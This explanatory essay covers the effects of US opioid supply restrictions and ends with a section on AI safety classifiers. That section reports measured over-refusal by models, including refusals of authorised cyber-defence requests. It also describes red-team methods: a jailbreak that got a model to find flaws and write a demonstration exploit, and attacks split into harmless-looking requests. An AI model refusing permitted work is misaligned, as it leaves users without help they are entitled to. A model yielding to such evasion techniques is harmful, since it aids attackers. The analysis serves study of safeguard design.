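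Evans and colleagues used national monthly and quarterly figures to estimate when, between 2009 and 2011, each trend most likely changed. Oxycodone prescriptions stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to rise in September. None of the seven other opioids that the Drug Enforcement Administration tracks showed a significant downward break in that quarter. Any alternative cause to the new tablet would therefore have to affect oxycodone and heroin but not the other opioids, and begin in the same few weeks.

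They also divided the states into four groups, according to whether oxycodone supply and heroin deaths before the change were each above or below the median. They treated heroin deaths as a sign of how easily people could buy the drug. Heroin deaths accelerated most in states where both figures had been high. The new trend there was steep enough to double the old death rate in about a year and a half.

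The paper's abstract says that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death". The national results are consistent with one-for-one replacement but don't establish it. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids showed no statistically significant change in trend, but a small reduction in deaths could produce the same result in noisy data.

The results by group are more informative than the national total. Combined deaths grew more slowly after the change in three of the four groups, but slightly faster in the group with plenty of both oxycodone and heroin. States with plenty of oxycodone but little heroin did significantly better than that group. The restriction's effect thus seems to have depended on how easily people could find heroin, although the improvement in the low-heroin states became less clear when Evans and colleagues added data from 2013 and 2014.

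### What users said

Surveys of users help show whether the people who lost OxyContin were the same people who took up heroin, which state death rates cannot establish. In one survey that Alpert and colleagues cite, researchers asked 153 OxyContin users from drug treatment programmes how they had responded to the new tablet. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of those had gone to heroin. Most of the others had moved to different forms of oxycodone. Only 3% said they had stopped taking drugs.

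These answers allow a rough check of whether *s* × *r*, the share who switch times the substitute's relative deadliness, was below 1. About 36% of the respondents gave up OxyContin, and nearly two-thirds of those took up heroin. Evans and colleagues estimate that 0.5% of heroin users die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.15% of people who take painkillers recreationally, so heroin is about 3.3 times as deadly. Multiplying the share who switched by 3.3 gives roughly 2.1, so deaths in this group should have risen. With a substitute this deadly, a restriction leaves deaths unchanged when about 30% of those who give up the original drug switch.

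However, people in treatment do not represent everyone who misused OxyContin. The survey would have missed a student who crushed a tablet at two parties and then lost interest, as well as anyone who quit without help because of the new tablet.

Price, potency and habit probably all contributed to the switch. Alpert and colleagues describe a common progression in which users begin by swallowing pills, snort or inject them as tolerance builds, and then turn to heroin because it is stronger and often cheaper. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* notes that people who had inhaled or injected their pills were especially likely to move to heroin. The new tablet was designed to prevent that kind of use, so these people had the most reason to look for another drug.

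### From heroin to fentanyl and cocaine

Drug policy researchers often call this kind of displacement a balloon effect, because a balloon squeezed in one place bulges in another. The term usually refers to shifts by suppliers. When governments restricted particular ingredients for methamphetamine, producers switched to unregulated ones and the effect on prices soon faded. Fentanyl production also moved, from China to Mexico, after China's ban. No other producer could supply the old OxyContin tablet, so buyers shifted first. Their demand may then have changed what the illegal market supplied.

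Powell and Pacula (2020) make this argument in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, which extends the comparison of states to 2017 and adjusts for each state's overall painkiller misuse. The link between earlier OxyContin misuse and heroin deaths kept strengthening until 2016. From 2013, deaths from synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, also grew much faster in the more exposed states. By 2017, a state one standard deviation more exposed had 4.5 more synthetic opioid deaths per 100,000 people and 4.7 more overdose deaths per 100,000 from all drugs. This increase in total overdose deaths was large and statistically significant, whereas the early studies had found no clear change.

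Powell and Pacula attribute the delay to the time traffickers needed to adapt. People who had lost OxyContin began buying heroin, which increased the number of customers. Dealers then stretched their heroin with fentanyl, a cheap filler that made each bag more dangerous.

Cocaine deaths fit this account. They also rose faster in the exposed states, by an additional 1.3 per 100,000 for each standard deviation of exposure, but only after fentanyl arrived. Cocaine deaths without a synthetic opioid stayed roughly flat. If former OxyContin users had simply taken up cocaine, cocaine deaths would have risen soon after 2010. The later rise suggests that dealers were mixing fentanyl into cocaine, on purpose or by accident, or that users were combining the two drugs.

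Fentanyl also attracted traffickers because a smuggler can carry far more doses of it than of heroin in the same weight. Zhao and Sun (2026), in *OxyContin reformulation and drug-related-arrest rates, property-related crimes, child maltreatment*, connect the move to heroin with the "Iron Law of Prohibition", the idea that restrictions on a drug favour more compact substitutes. Fentanyl is a more extreme example of such a substitute than heroin.

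In the first version of their paper, Powell and Pacula estimated that the new tablet caused 1.7 deaths per 100,000 people nationwide in 2013 and 8.7 per 100,000 in 2017. In a country of about 325 million people, the 2017 rate comes to roughly 28,000 deaths that year. Like the 80% estimate for heroin, this estimate relies on a comparison with a hypothetical country with no OxyContin misuse, and it implies that overdose deaths would otherwise have gradually declined after 2010. Powell and Pacula warn that this decline may come from extrapolating too far. The estimate is better read as a sign that the effect could be very large than as a count of deaths.

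### How strong is the causal claim?

Compton and colleagues argued in a 2016 review that neither Purdue's new tablet nor other policies were the main cause of the heroin epidemic, because heroin use had begun to rise before them. Alpert and colleagues accept that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but reply that a gradual trend does not explain a sudden acceleration in 2010. Price does not explain it either. Heroin prices did not fall more in exposed states than elsewhere, and Evans and colleagues calculate that the small national price fall after 2010 could explain the rise in deaths only if each 1% cut in price increased heroin use by more than 15%. The earlier growth of the heroin trade still matters, because it made a substitute available. If Purdue had changed the tablet in 1996, when heroin was more expensive and harder to find outside the cities, fewer people might have switched.

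*Increases in Heroin Overdose Deaths*, a CDC report on 28 states, shows that death rates from heroin and prescription opioids tended to move in the same direction between 2010 and 2012. If users were switching from pills to heroin, pill deaths should have fallen most in the states where heroin deaths rose most. Addiction of every kind may have been spreading faster in some states than in others, which would hide substitution in a simple comparison. But the pattern suggests that many of the new heroin deaths were part of a wider growth in opioid use.

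Substitution could substantially increase heroin use even if few pill users ever try heroin. Evans and colleagues report that less than 1% of people who had recently used painkillers recreationally said they had ever used heroin, while 79% of current heroin users had used painkillers recreationally first. Both figures can hold because pill users outnumbered heroin users by roughly ten to one in 2014. At that ratio, if 3% of pill users moved to heroin, the number of heroin users would rise by 30%.

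Evidence from individuals is harder to reconcile with the state comparisons. *The impact of the abuse-deterrent reformulation of extended-release OxyContin* (Wolff, Dowd and colleagues, 2020) used the national drug survey to compare people who had misused OxyContin before the change with people who had misused other painkillers. The sample had 81,400 adults, according to *The Impact of Abuse-Deterrent Formulation of Extended-Release OxyContin on Non-Medical Use*. After 2010, the OxyContin group's odds of starting heroin fell by more than half relative to the other group (odds ratio 0.42), but its odds of using heroin at all did not change (1.01).

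Both results could be true for several reasons. The survey covers households, so it misses people who have died and many who are homeless or in jail, and heroin users often conceal their use. Many of the heaviest OxyContin users may have tried heroin before 2010, so they could not start it afterwards. And if the growing heroin trade also drew in people who misused other pills, comparing them with OxyContin misusers would not reveal the increase. Still, the finding by Wolff and colleagues is good evidence that the typical person who had misused OxyContin did not move to heroin, so the deaths must have come mostly from a high-risk minority.

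Geography is the main difficulty in linking fentanyl deaths to the loss of prescription opioids. Dealers mostly sold white powder heroin east of the Mississippi and black tar heroin west of it. Fentanyl mixes more easily with powder and took hold in the east first. If OxyContin misuse was also more common in the east, fentanyl deaths could have risen in the states with more misuse because of the kind of heroin sold there, regardless of what Purdue did.

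Powell and Pacula have a partial answer. OxyContin misuse differed widely even between neighbouring states, so it was not just a regional trait. Their results also changed little when they adjusted for population, age, race and the share of residents born abroad, though none of these measures the type of heroin on sale. Alpert and colleagues found a similar effect on heroin deaths when they analysed the western states alone. But that estimate was imprecise because it used only a quarter of the data, and it stops in 2013, before fentanyl had spread far.

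A later dispute shows how fentanyl's spread can distort estimates of a drug policy's effect. *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon* first found 1.83 additional overdose deaths per 100,000 people every six months after Oregon decriminalised drug possession, but the increase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for when fentanyl reached each state. The same adjustment would not settle the OxyContin question. If Powell and Pacula are right, fentanyl's arrival was itself partly a result of the new tablet, and adjusting for it would remove the effect they were trying to measure. If they are wrong, failing to adjust for it would attribute to the tablet deaths that would have happened anyway. Fentanyl is so cheap and compact that traffickers would probably have adopted it eventually, and a larger heroin market may mainly have affected when and where.

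Zhao and Sun applied the state comparison to crime and welfare data for 2001 to 2019. They found that arrests for drug violations and thefts of motor vehicles rose more in exposed states, which they attribute to users paying for heroin. This fits the substitution account but adds little independent support, because the study uses the same measure of exposure, with the same weaknesses. Zhao and Sun also tested several other outcomes, including burglary, child maltreatment and food pantry use, so one or two results may appear significant by chance.

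### People who never start

All of this concerns people who were already misusing opioids in 2010. A tablet that is hard to crush might also keep others from starting, such as a teenager who finds her grandmother's pills and cannot easily snort them. These benefits would build up slowly and would not appear in the death rates of the first few years.

Some evidence suggests that fewer young people started using heroin. DiNardi found that after the change, adolescents in states where OxyContin misuse had been more common were less likely to report ever having used heroin. The difference was 1.7 percentage points for each percentage point of earlier misuse (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 2.7), or about 0.4 points for a state where earlier misuse was one standard deviation higher. Alpert and colleagues, by contrast, found that heroin deaths among people under 25 rose in these states. The two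 findings do not necessarily conflict, because a 23-year-old who died of heroin in 2012 may well have begun with the old tablets at 17.

Powell and Pacula looked for a decline in new addiction and did not find one. The number of people entering opioid treatment for the first time rose in exposed states up to 2017, whereas a decline in new addiction should have made it fall. But people often use opioids for years before they first seek treatment, so these figures must include many who began before 2010.

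*Abuse-deterrent formulations and opioid-related harms in North Carolina, 2010-2018* found no clear difference in overdoses over six months between patients on abuse-deterrent long-acting opioids and those on ordinary long-acting ones. Diagnoses of opioid use disorder were less common among patients on the deterrent pills for the first six weeks and more common after that. Any protection these pills offer may therefore come mainly from keeping crushable tablets away from people without a prescription.

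Evans and colleagues think the total number of people misusing pills or heroin probably fell after 2010. They roughly estimate that the new tablet might eventually prevent about 120 opioid and heroin deaths a year, and fewer if fentanyl continued to contaminate the supply. Heroin killed more than 10,000 people in 2014. The estimate depends on uncertain survey figures, but it suggests that the benefit to future users might take a long time to outweigh the deaths among existing ones. Heroin users who die of an overdose do so, on average, five to ten years after they start, so the switch from pills to heroin could keep causing deaths for a decade or more.

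## When did opioid restrictions save lives?

Some American restrictions on opioids lowered total overdose deaths. The clearest cases are five states where an old prescribing rule kept OxyContin from catching on after its launch in 1996, and places where authorities later shut down doctors and clinics that sold pills with little medical justification. Laws that make doctors check a patient's prescription history reduce prescribing, but researchers disagree about whether they reduce deaths.

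### Five states where OxyContin sold poorly

*Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) studied states with triplicate prescription programmes. Doctors in these states had to prescribe tightly controlled drugs such as oxycodone on a state-issued form with three copies, one each for the doctor, the pharmacy and a state agency. Doctors disliked the paperwork and worried that officials would question their judgement. In 2001, only 57.6% of California's doctors requested the forms, and the rest could not prescribe these drugs.

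California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas had triplicate programmes when Purdue launched OxyContin. The states had adopted these programmes between 1939 and 1982, so they cannot have been a response to the drug. Purdue's own market research, later revealed through lawsuits and investigations, found that doctors in triplicate states would rarely prescribe OxyContin, and recommended promoting it only in other states. By 2000, the other states were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person. Both groups received nearly the same amount of hydrocodone, which the programmes did not cover, so doctors in the five states were not simply more reluctant to treat pain with opioids.

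The researchers compared death rates with a model much like the one in Alpert, Powell and Pacula's earlier study of the new OxyContin tablet, but counted a state as exposed if it had no triplicate programme in 1996. Before the launch, overdose deaths followed similar trends in the two groups and were somewhat more common in the triplicate states. Within a few years they were more common in the exposed states. Relative to the early 1990s, the exposed states had 1.3 additional overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year in 1996–2000, 4.5 in 2001–2010 and 7.8 in 2011–2017. Over the whole period, they averaged 12.32 overdose deaths per 100,000 a year. The estimates imply that having triplicate programmes at the launch would have reduced this rate by 4.21, or 34%.

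The gap remained when Alpert and colleagues compared the four largest of the five states with the four largest other states, and when they looked only at big cities. These checks matter because the group is small and four of its members are among the country's largest states, so something else about them might explain the gap. No other combination of five states had such slow growth in all three periods. Suicides and deaths from alcoholic liver disease did not follow the same pattern, which is evidence against a general decline in living conditions outside the five states as the explanation.

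The result also held when the researchers allowed each region of the country its own trend. This reduces the geographic problem that complicates research on the new tablet. So does the fact that New York and Illinois are both in the part of the country that fentanyl reached first.

Alpert and colleagues also calculate that OxyContin's introduction explains 79% of the national rise in overdose death rates since 1996. This is a rough extrapolation, because it estimates what would have happened without any OxyContin, and even the triplicate states had some. The study does not measure harm from undertreatment, and some patients in the five states may have gone without a drug that would have helped them.

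### The forms or the marketing?

Comparing Michigan and Indiana with other states helps separate the effect of the forms from the effect of Purdue's marketing. Both states ended their triplicate programmes in 1994, two years before Purdue launched OxyContin. In 1995 their doctors still prescribed about as little oxycodone as doctors in the five triplicate states, yet their overdose deaths grew almost exactly as fast as those in states that had never used the forms. This suggests that cautious prescribing habits were not what protected the triplicate states.

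Triplicate programmes therefore seem to have mattered because they were in force when Purdue was deciding where to sell OxyContin. The company then sent its sales staff mainly to doctors who already prescribed the most opioids, which kept the early gap going. All five states had dropped their programmes by 2004, yet in 2013–2016 doctors in the other states were still receiving 44% to 71% more per resident in OxyContin-related meals, travel and other payments. The researchers had no state-level marketing figures for the 1990s, and two former triplicate states are a small comparison group, but Purdue's documents support the same explanation.

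The five states also did better in the later waves of the epidemic. Heroin deaths rose less there after 2010, though the difference was not statistically significant, and deaths from fentanyl and similar drugs rose much less there from 2014. Fewer people in these states had been misusing the old tablet when Purdue replaced it, so fewer had reason to seek a substitute.

### Closing Florida's pill mills

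Florida acted much later, when many people were already addicted. After 2007 it became notorious for pill mills, clinics that prescribed large quantities of opioids and sedatives with little medical justification. *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014) reports that in 2010, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices worked in Florida.

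Florida required pain clinics to register from January 2010. Federal and local police began joint investigations the next month and raided clinics across Florida in February 2011. That July, the state banned doctors from dispensing the more dangerous controlled drugs from their offices, and in September pharmacies had to start reporting to a new prescription database. About 250 clinics had closed by 2013, and none of the 98 high-volume dispensers was left.

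In Florida, deaths from opioid painkillers fell by 668 between 2010 and 2012, from 2,560 to 1,892, and oxycodone deaths fell by about half. Heroin deaths rose by 60, from 48 to 108. The heroin count is probably too low, because the body turns heroin into morphine and a medical examiner may find only the morphine. Recorded morphine deaths rose by 152. Even if all of those additional deaths were from heroin, heroin deaths would have risen by 212, far less than deaths from other painkillers fell. Total drug deaths, which do not depend on this classification, fell by 535.

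These figures alone don't prove that the crackdown caused the decline. Purdue released its new tablet in the middle of the crackdown, though most of the decline in oxycodone deaths came later. *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida* notes that opioid distribution began to fall at the same time in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia, which shared no policy that would explain it.

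*Opioid overdose deaths and Florida's crackdown on pill mills* (Kennedy-Hendricks, Richey and colleagues, 2016) compared Florida with North Carolina. It estimated that Florida would have had 1,029 more deaths from prescription opioids over 34 months if its death rates had changed in step with North Carolina's. The estimated reduction grew each year, from 0.6 deaths per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.0 in 2012. Heroin deaths rose in Florida, as they did in other states, but were lower than the comparison predicted.

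A single comparison state leaves room for error, and the data stop in 2012, before fentanyl spread. *The evolving epidemiology of opioid use disorder* reports that Florida had 7,827 overdose deaths in 2022, and that most of those caused by opioids involved fentanyl. That is nearly three times the 2012 total. Fentanyl also spread in states without a crackdown, so the increase does not show that Florida's policy failed, but nobody knows how many of the people who died were former pill mill customers.

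### Removing one supplier at a time

Nationwide studies of individual closures provide evidence from beyond Florida. *Disrupting drug markets* (Soliman, 2025) examined the Drug Enforcement Administration's actions against doctors who overprescribed opioids. About 1% of prescribers accounted for nearly half of all doses, which helps explain why removing a single doctor reduced opioid dispensing in the whole county by 10%. Neighbouring areas did not make up the difference.

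Some users did switch to heroin. *Targeted supply-side enforcement in the controlled substance market* (Soliman, American Economic Association, 2025) reports that heroin deaths rose by 50% after a crackdown, but prescription opioid deaths fell by two for each additional heroin death. Street prices for diverted pills also rose by 30% to 40%. Soliman suggests that the crackdown saved lives on balance partly because fewer people began misusing pills.

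Donahoe's *Supplier Enforcement and the Opioid Crisis* examined all 540 publicly reported closures of doctors, pharmacies and distributors between 2006 and 2014. It compared counties within the same state at the same time, so statewide laws and regional changes in the heroin trade should not distort the results. The closures removed only about 4% of the national opioid supply but prevented an estimated 5,948 overdose deaths. The relationship between enforcement and deaths was the same in Florida as elsewhere. The paper found no increase in heroin deaths, even in the two years after the 100 largest closures.

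The two studies' findings on heroin are more consistent than they seem. Donahoe's data rule out a rise in heroin deaths larger than 54% of the fall in prescription opioid deaths. Soliman estimates that the rise was 50% of the fall, just within that limit. Both results are compatible with moderate switching to heroin and a clear net saving of lives.

Many states have tried to do the same by law, with rules on who may own a pain clinic and how it must operate. Mizushima, Powell and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulating Quasi-Legal Markets* that these laws reduced problematic prescribing and lowered population-wide overdose death rates. Penn LDI's *Securing Abandoned Houses May Prevent Fatal Opioid Overdoses*, a digest of several studies, adds that opioid shipments to practitioners fell 74% and that deaths fell more than the drop in prescribing would suggest. The researchers found no substantial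 move to illegal drugs.

*Spatiotemporal Analysis of the Association Between Pain Management Clinic Laws and Opioid* (2021) reached a different conclusion about heroin. Where pain clinic laws carried criminal penalties, total opioid deaths were 14% lower, but heroin deaths were about 2.6 times as high and synthetic opioid deaths 1.8 times as high. These numbers are hard to reconcile because heroin and fentanyl caused a large share of opioid deaths from 2010 to 2018, the period studied. Heroin and fentanyl may also have been spreading fastest in the states that passed strict laws. The evidence that closing bad suppliers reduces total deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves heroin use unchanged.

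### Checking a database before prescribing

A prescription monitoring programme is a state database of prescriptions for controlled drugs. One purpose is to catch doctor shopping, in which a person collects overlapping prescriptions from several doctors who don't know about each other. *Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities* reports that few doctors checked the databases when this was voluntary, so many states made it compulsory.

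Researchers broadly agree that requiring doctors to check prescription databases moderately reduces prescribing and misuse. Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, cite work by Buchmueller and Carey, who found less doctor shopping and fewer excessive prescriptions among Medicare patients. But Alpert and colleagues cite research finding that the hassle to doctors could explain a large share of the fall in prescribing. That hassle discourages prescriptions for honest patients too. *Opioid deprescribing* links use of the databases to strained trust and undertreated pain.

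Balestra and colleagues studied electronic monitoring programmes, compulsory or not, as states introduced them between 1993 and 2018. The number of opioid prescriptions in commercial insurance records fell by 14%. Doctors prescribed to fewer people rather than lowering doses or shortening prescriptions. First prescriptions fell by the largest percentage, but most of the drop in volume came from long-term users, who were the most likely to be dependent.

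Some of these patients went to doctors in other states. Others turned to heroin, and the number of people who reported using it rose by 9%. The researchers estimate that one person started heroin for every six who lost legal access to opioids. Deaths from prescription opioids fell, deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids rose by about 14%, and total deaths did not change. As explained earlier, deaths fall only if *s* × *r* is below 1. With one in six switching, deaths would stay the same if the illegal drugs were six times as deadly as the prescriptions they replaced, which is plausible with fentanyl in the supply.

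Other studies had mixed results. Mallatt (2018), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Prescriptions*, found that prescription monitoring databases reduced oxycodone shipments by 8%, mostly through fewer high-dose pills. Balestra and colleagues review a study by Pardo that found fewer opioid overdoses under monitoring and one by Meinhofer that found no relation with deaths. Where checking the databases was compulsory, Grecu, Dave and Saffer found fewer opioid deaths among younger adults, but Kim found more heroin deaths.

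Some studies find hardly any effect on prescribing. McGinty and colleagues examined compulsory checks, pill mill laws and limits on prescriptions in 13 states, using records of 7.7 million adults with commercial insurance. Medical Xpress' *State laws linked to very small changes in opioid prescribing* (2022) reports that the changes were small and could have been due to chance. Insurance records miss prescriptions that customers pay for in cash, so they capture pill mill prescribing poorly. But they should show how compulsory checks affected ordinary patients, and there the study conflicts with the others.

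Much of the disagreement probably arises because states adopt drug policies when deaths are already climbing. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* associates compulsory checks with fewer deaths from natural opioids and methadone, but it also associates laws that widen access to naloxone with 1,344 additional overdose deaths per 300 million people. Naloxone is an antidote, so these laws are unlikely to have caused so many deaths. More likely, states with a growing fentanyl problem passed them, and the same bias could make monitoring programmes appear to increase heroin deaths.

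### Supplying a safer substitute

Methadone and buprenorphine are opioids that doctors use to treat addiction. They act on the same receptors as heroin but last much longer, so a regular dose prevents withdrawal and reduces craving without the repeated highs and lows. Patients also know what they are taking. Buprenorphine has the added advantage of slowing breathing less than methadone does. A health system that offers these medicines deliberately substitutes a less dangerous opioid for the one a patient depends on.

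People die much less often while taking these drugs. *Suboxone*, a review of buprenorphine's history, cites a systematic review in which the death rate from all causes during treatment with either drug was less than half the rate outside treatment. *Mortality, Causes of Death, and Predictors of Death among Patients*, a study of Norway's national programme from 1998 to 2016, describes this reduction as well established and largely due to fewer overdoses.

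These comparisons probably overstate the effect somewhat. The systematic review also found fewer deaths from cancer and heart disease during treatment, although methadone does not prevent cancer. Patients in treatment see doctors regularly, and those who stay in it may already have been healthier or more settled. But there is an obvious way for treatment to reduce overdoses, since patients on a steady dose stay tolerant to opioids and have less need to buy them from a dealer.

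Opioid addiction remains dangerous even when treated with these medicines. *Methadone vs Buprenorphine-Naloxone in Opioid Overdose Survivors* found that, among people in Ontario who started treatment after surviving an overdose, 5.6% of those given methadone and 7.1% of those given buprenorphine with naloxone died within a year. *Non-fatal overdose risk during and after opioid agonist treatment* (Domzaridou, Carr and colleagues, 2022) notes that the risk of a fatal overdose is higher both when patients start treatment and when they stop. A restriction that interrupts treatment could therefore cause the deaths it is meant to prevent, so it mattered that some institutions applied CDC's dose thresholds to these medicines.

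### Why some restrictions worked

Timing is one likely reason. The triplicate programmes limited OxyContin before many people depended on it, whereas the new tablet replaced the old one in 2010, when many people already did. The triplicate study is a strong test of early restriction against no restriction, but no study has tested the same policy both early and late. The evidence that early restriction works better comes from comparing different policies, so it is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because people who have never become dependent do not need another drug to avoid withdrawal.

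Late restriction can still save lives if it lasts. Australia's heroin supply collapsed in 2001, when the country already had many dependent users. In *Opioid Use, Health, and Crime*, Moore and Schnepel used records of drug offences to follow individual users for eight years. At first, switching to other drugs and a rise in crime, including homicides, offset the gains from fewer overdoses. Most of these harms faded, but deaths stayed lower, which saved about one in 48 people in the sample. An evaluation that stopped after a year or two would have missed most of the benefit. However, heroin was already illegal, so users were not leaving a regulated supply for an unregulated one.

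Researchers have come closer to testing whether targeting the worst suppliers helps. The studies of closures measure the effect of targeting directly. Deaths fell by more than prescribing did, as one would expect if the laws mostly removed dangerous supply. But nobody has compared targeted and general restrictions in the same places at the same time. Donahoe offers two possible explanations, without settling on either, for why he found no rise in heroin deaths when studies of broader policies did. Enforcement may also have discouraged local drug dealers, or the earlier studies may have attributed heroin deaths to prescribing policies when the heroin trade was growing anyway.

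Florida's timing may also have been lucky. Medical examiners there attributed only 0.3 deaths per 100,000 people to heroin in 2010, well below the national rate even if they missed some. The new OxyContin tablet did the least harm in states where heroin was hard to find, so closing the pill mills may have worked partly because their customers had no convenient substitute. The same raids could have worse results in a city where fentanyl is easy to find.

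The role of treatment is the least tested of these explanations. Good evidence shows that methadone and buprenorphine lower deaths, but none of these studies measured whether a restriction did less harm where treatment was easier to get. In the British Columbia study of interrupted prescriptions, losing a prescribed opioid raised overdose risk somewhat less among addicted patients who had recently received medication for their addiction than among those who had not. This hints that, for individual patients, treatment reduces the danger of being cut off without removing it.

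## How often do AI safeguards turn away legitimate users?

Even an accurate safety classifier blocks mostly legitimate users when malicious requests are rare. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones.

The same calculation works for any classifier. If *p* is the share of requests that are malicious, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then:

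share of blocks that are correct = (*p* × *c*) / (*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

When malicious requests are this rare, catching more of them hardly changes the share of blocks that are correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the classifier would have to flag no more than about one in 10,000 legitimate requests. If a tenth of all requests were malicious, about 92% of the original classifier's blocks would be correct. Without knowing *p*, nobody can tell from the number of blocks how many were mistakes.

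The false positive rate also depends on whether a developer counts requests or sessions. A session is one continuous conversation or piece of work and may contain dozens of requests. If a classifier wrongly flags one legitimate request in 1,000, independently each time, about 4.9% of sessions with 50 requests will include at least one false positive.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws). They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find flaws that the user might want to repair or attack. Finally, they block a "safety margin" of requests that Anthropic knows are probably benign. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Claude Fable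 5, which it released in June 2026, than for any earlier launch.

The margin allows for classifier errors, since a harmful request that looks somewhat more innocent than it is may still fall inside the margin and be blocked. It also provides some protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks work only for a narrow kind of request, so if someone uses one to get an answer that Anthropic would normally block, it will often be an answer from the margin, which was unlikely to do harm.

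Whether a wide margin is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that allowing a malicious request does *h* times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one. Blocking is then the better choice whenever the chance that a request is malicious exceeds 1/(1 + *h*). If *h* is 10,000, a developer should block a request with a 1 in 5,000 chance of being malicious, even though 4,999 of every 5,000 people who send such requests are legitimate.

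This argument works only if the block prevents the damage. If an attacker can easily get the same help from a weaker model, *h* is much smaller and a wide margin is harder to justify. A good fallback makes each false positive less harmful, so the developer can reasonably block more.

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code to demonstrate an attack. Anthropic investigated and found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, so blocking these requests prevented little. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms in routine coding and debugging. It had a strong reason to do so, because the Amazon report had led to US export controls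 that took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks.

Blocking individually harmless requests can still make sense if an attacker could combine the answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes about 74 hours of testing by the contractor Trajectory Labs. The testers divided attacks into small requests that each looked defensive or educational. They obtained a working exploit in four sessions, but each time a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects less capable models could produce comparable results on their own, so these sessions are only weak evidence for blocking a wider range of harmless requests.

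Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not intended to catch the blocked content. If a virologist asks an honest question about a subject that Anthropic intends to block, the block is not a false positive, even though a legitimate user has gone without help. The company's false positive figures therefore leave out part of the undertreatment harm.

### Do models that refuse more also prevent more harm?

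For a single classifier, a wider margin means more false positives and fewer missed attacks. It doesn't follow that a model which refuses more harmless requests is safer than one which refuses fewer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models on harmless and harmful prompts, and used two of these models to judge all the answers. They report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. (One model in their full results, Mistral-7B, refused only 0.04%.)

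If developers had to accept more over-refusal to get more safety, the models that refused the most harmless prompts should have answered the fewest harmful ones. Instead, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032, or practically zero. These six models show how widely the combinations varied:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% |
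| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 2.91% | 0.33% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Airavata did badly on both measures, while the larger Qwen model did almost perfectly on both. Developers can therefore reduce over-refusal without making a model more dangerous if they can train it to better distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

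Successive versions of Qwen illustrate the difference between making a model more cautious and improving its judgement. Between Qwen-1.5-7B and Qwen-2-7B, unsafe answers fell from 4.30% to 0.33% but over-refusal rose from 0.85% to 2.91%, which looks like greater caution. In the next version, over-refusal fell to 0.80% without an increase in unsafe answers, which suggests better judgement.

A trade-off can still exist within one model. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, without its classifiers, on sensitive but benign requests and on harmful ones. With no added instructions, the model refused none of the benign requests and gave a harmless response to 94.67% of the harmful ones. With the instructions Anthropic uses in its chat service, it refused 0.34% of the benign requests and gave a harmless response to 99.53% of the harmful ones. The instructions added about one refusal per 300 benign requests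 and removed about nine-tenths of the unsafe answers.

The near-zero correlation is also imprecise. With only 21 models, the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative to a moderate positive correlation (roughly −0.46 to 0.41). The two judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal but much less about which answers were harmful, and noisy measurement tends to push a correlation towards zero. The models are also older and mostly small, and two of the four test sets concern how models talk about social groups, not cybersecurity or biology. The study is good evidence that frequent refusals do not prove a model is safe, but weaker evidence about the trade-off facing developers of the most capable models.

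Over-refusal scores also depend heavily on the test prompts. The model Airavata refused 40.70% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench but only 1.56% of those in another test set, XSTest. Both sets were published in 2024, when models often reacted to single alarming words. One XSTest prompt asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop a running program. Llama-2 refused, saying it could not help harm any living being. Such prompts were chosen to provoke mistakes, so the scores help compare models but do not show how often ordinary users are refused.

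Mistaken refusals affect some users more than others. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people, its highest rate for any group. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

### Refusals to people defending networks

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests to AI models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The students were authorised to do this work, so every refusal was a false positive.

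The three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so these rates shouldn't be applied to models released in 2026.

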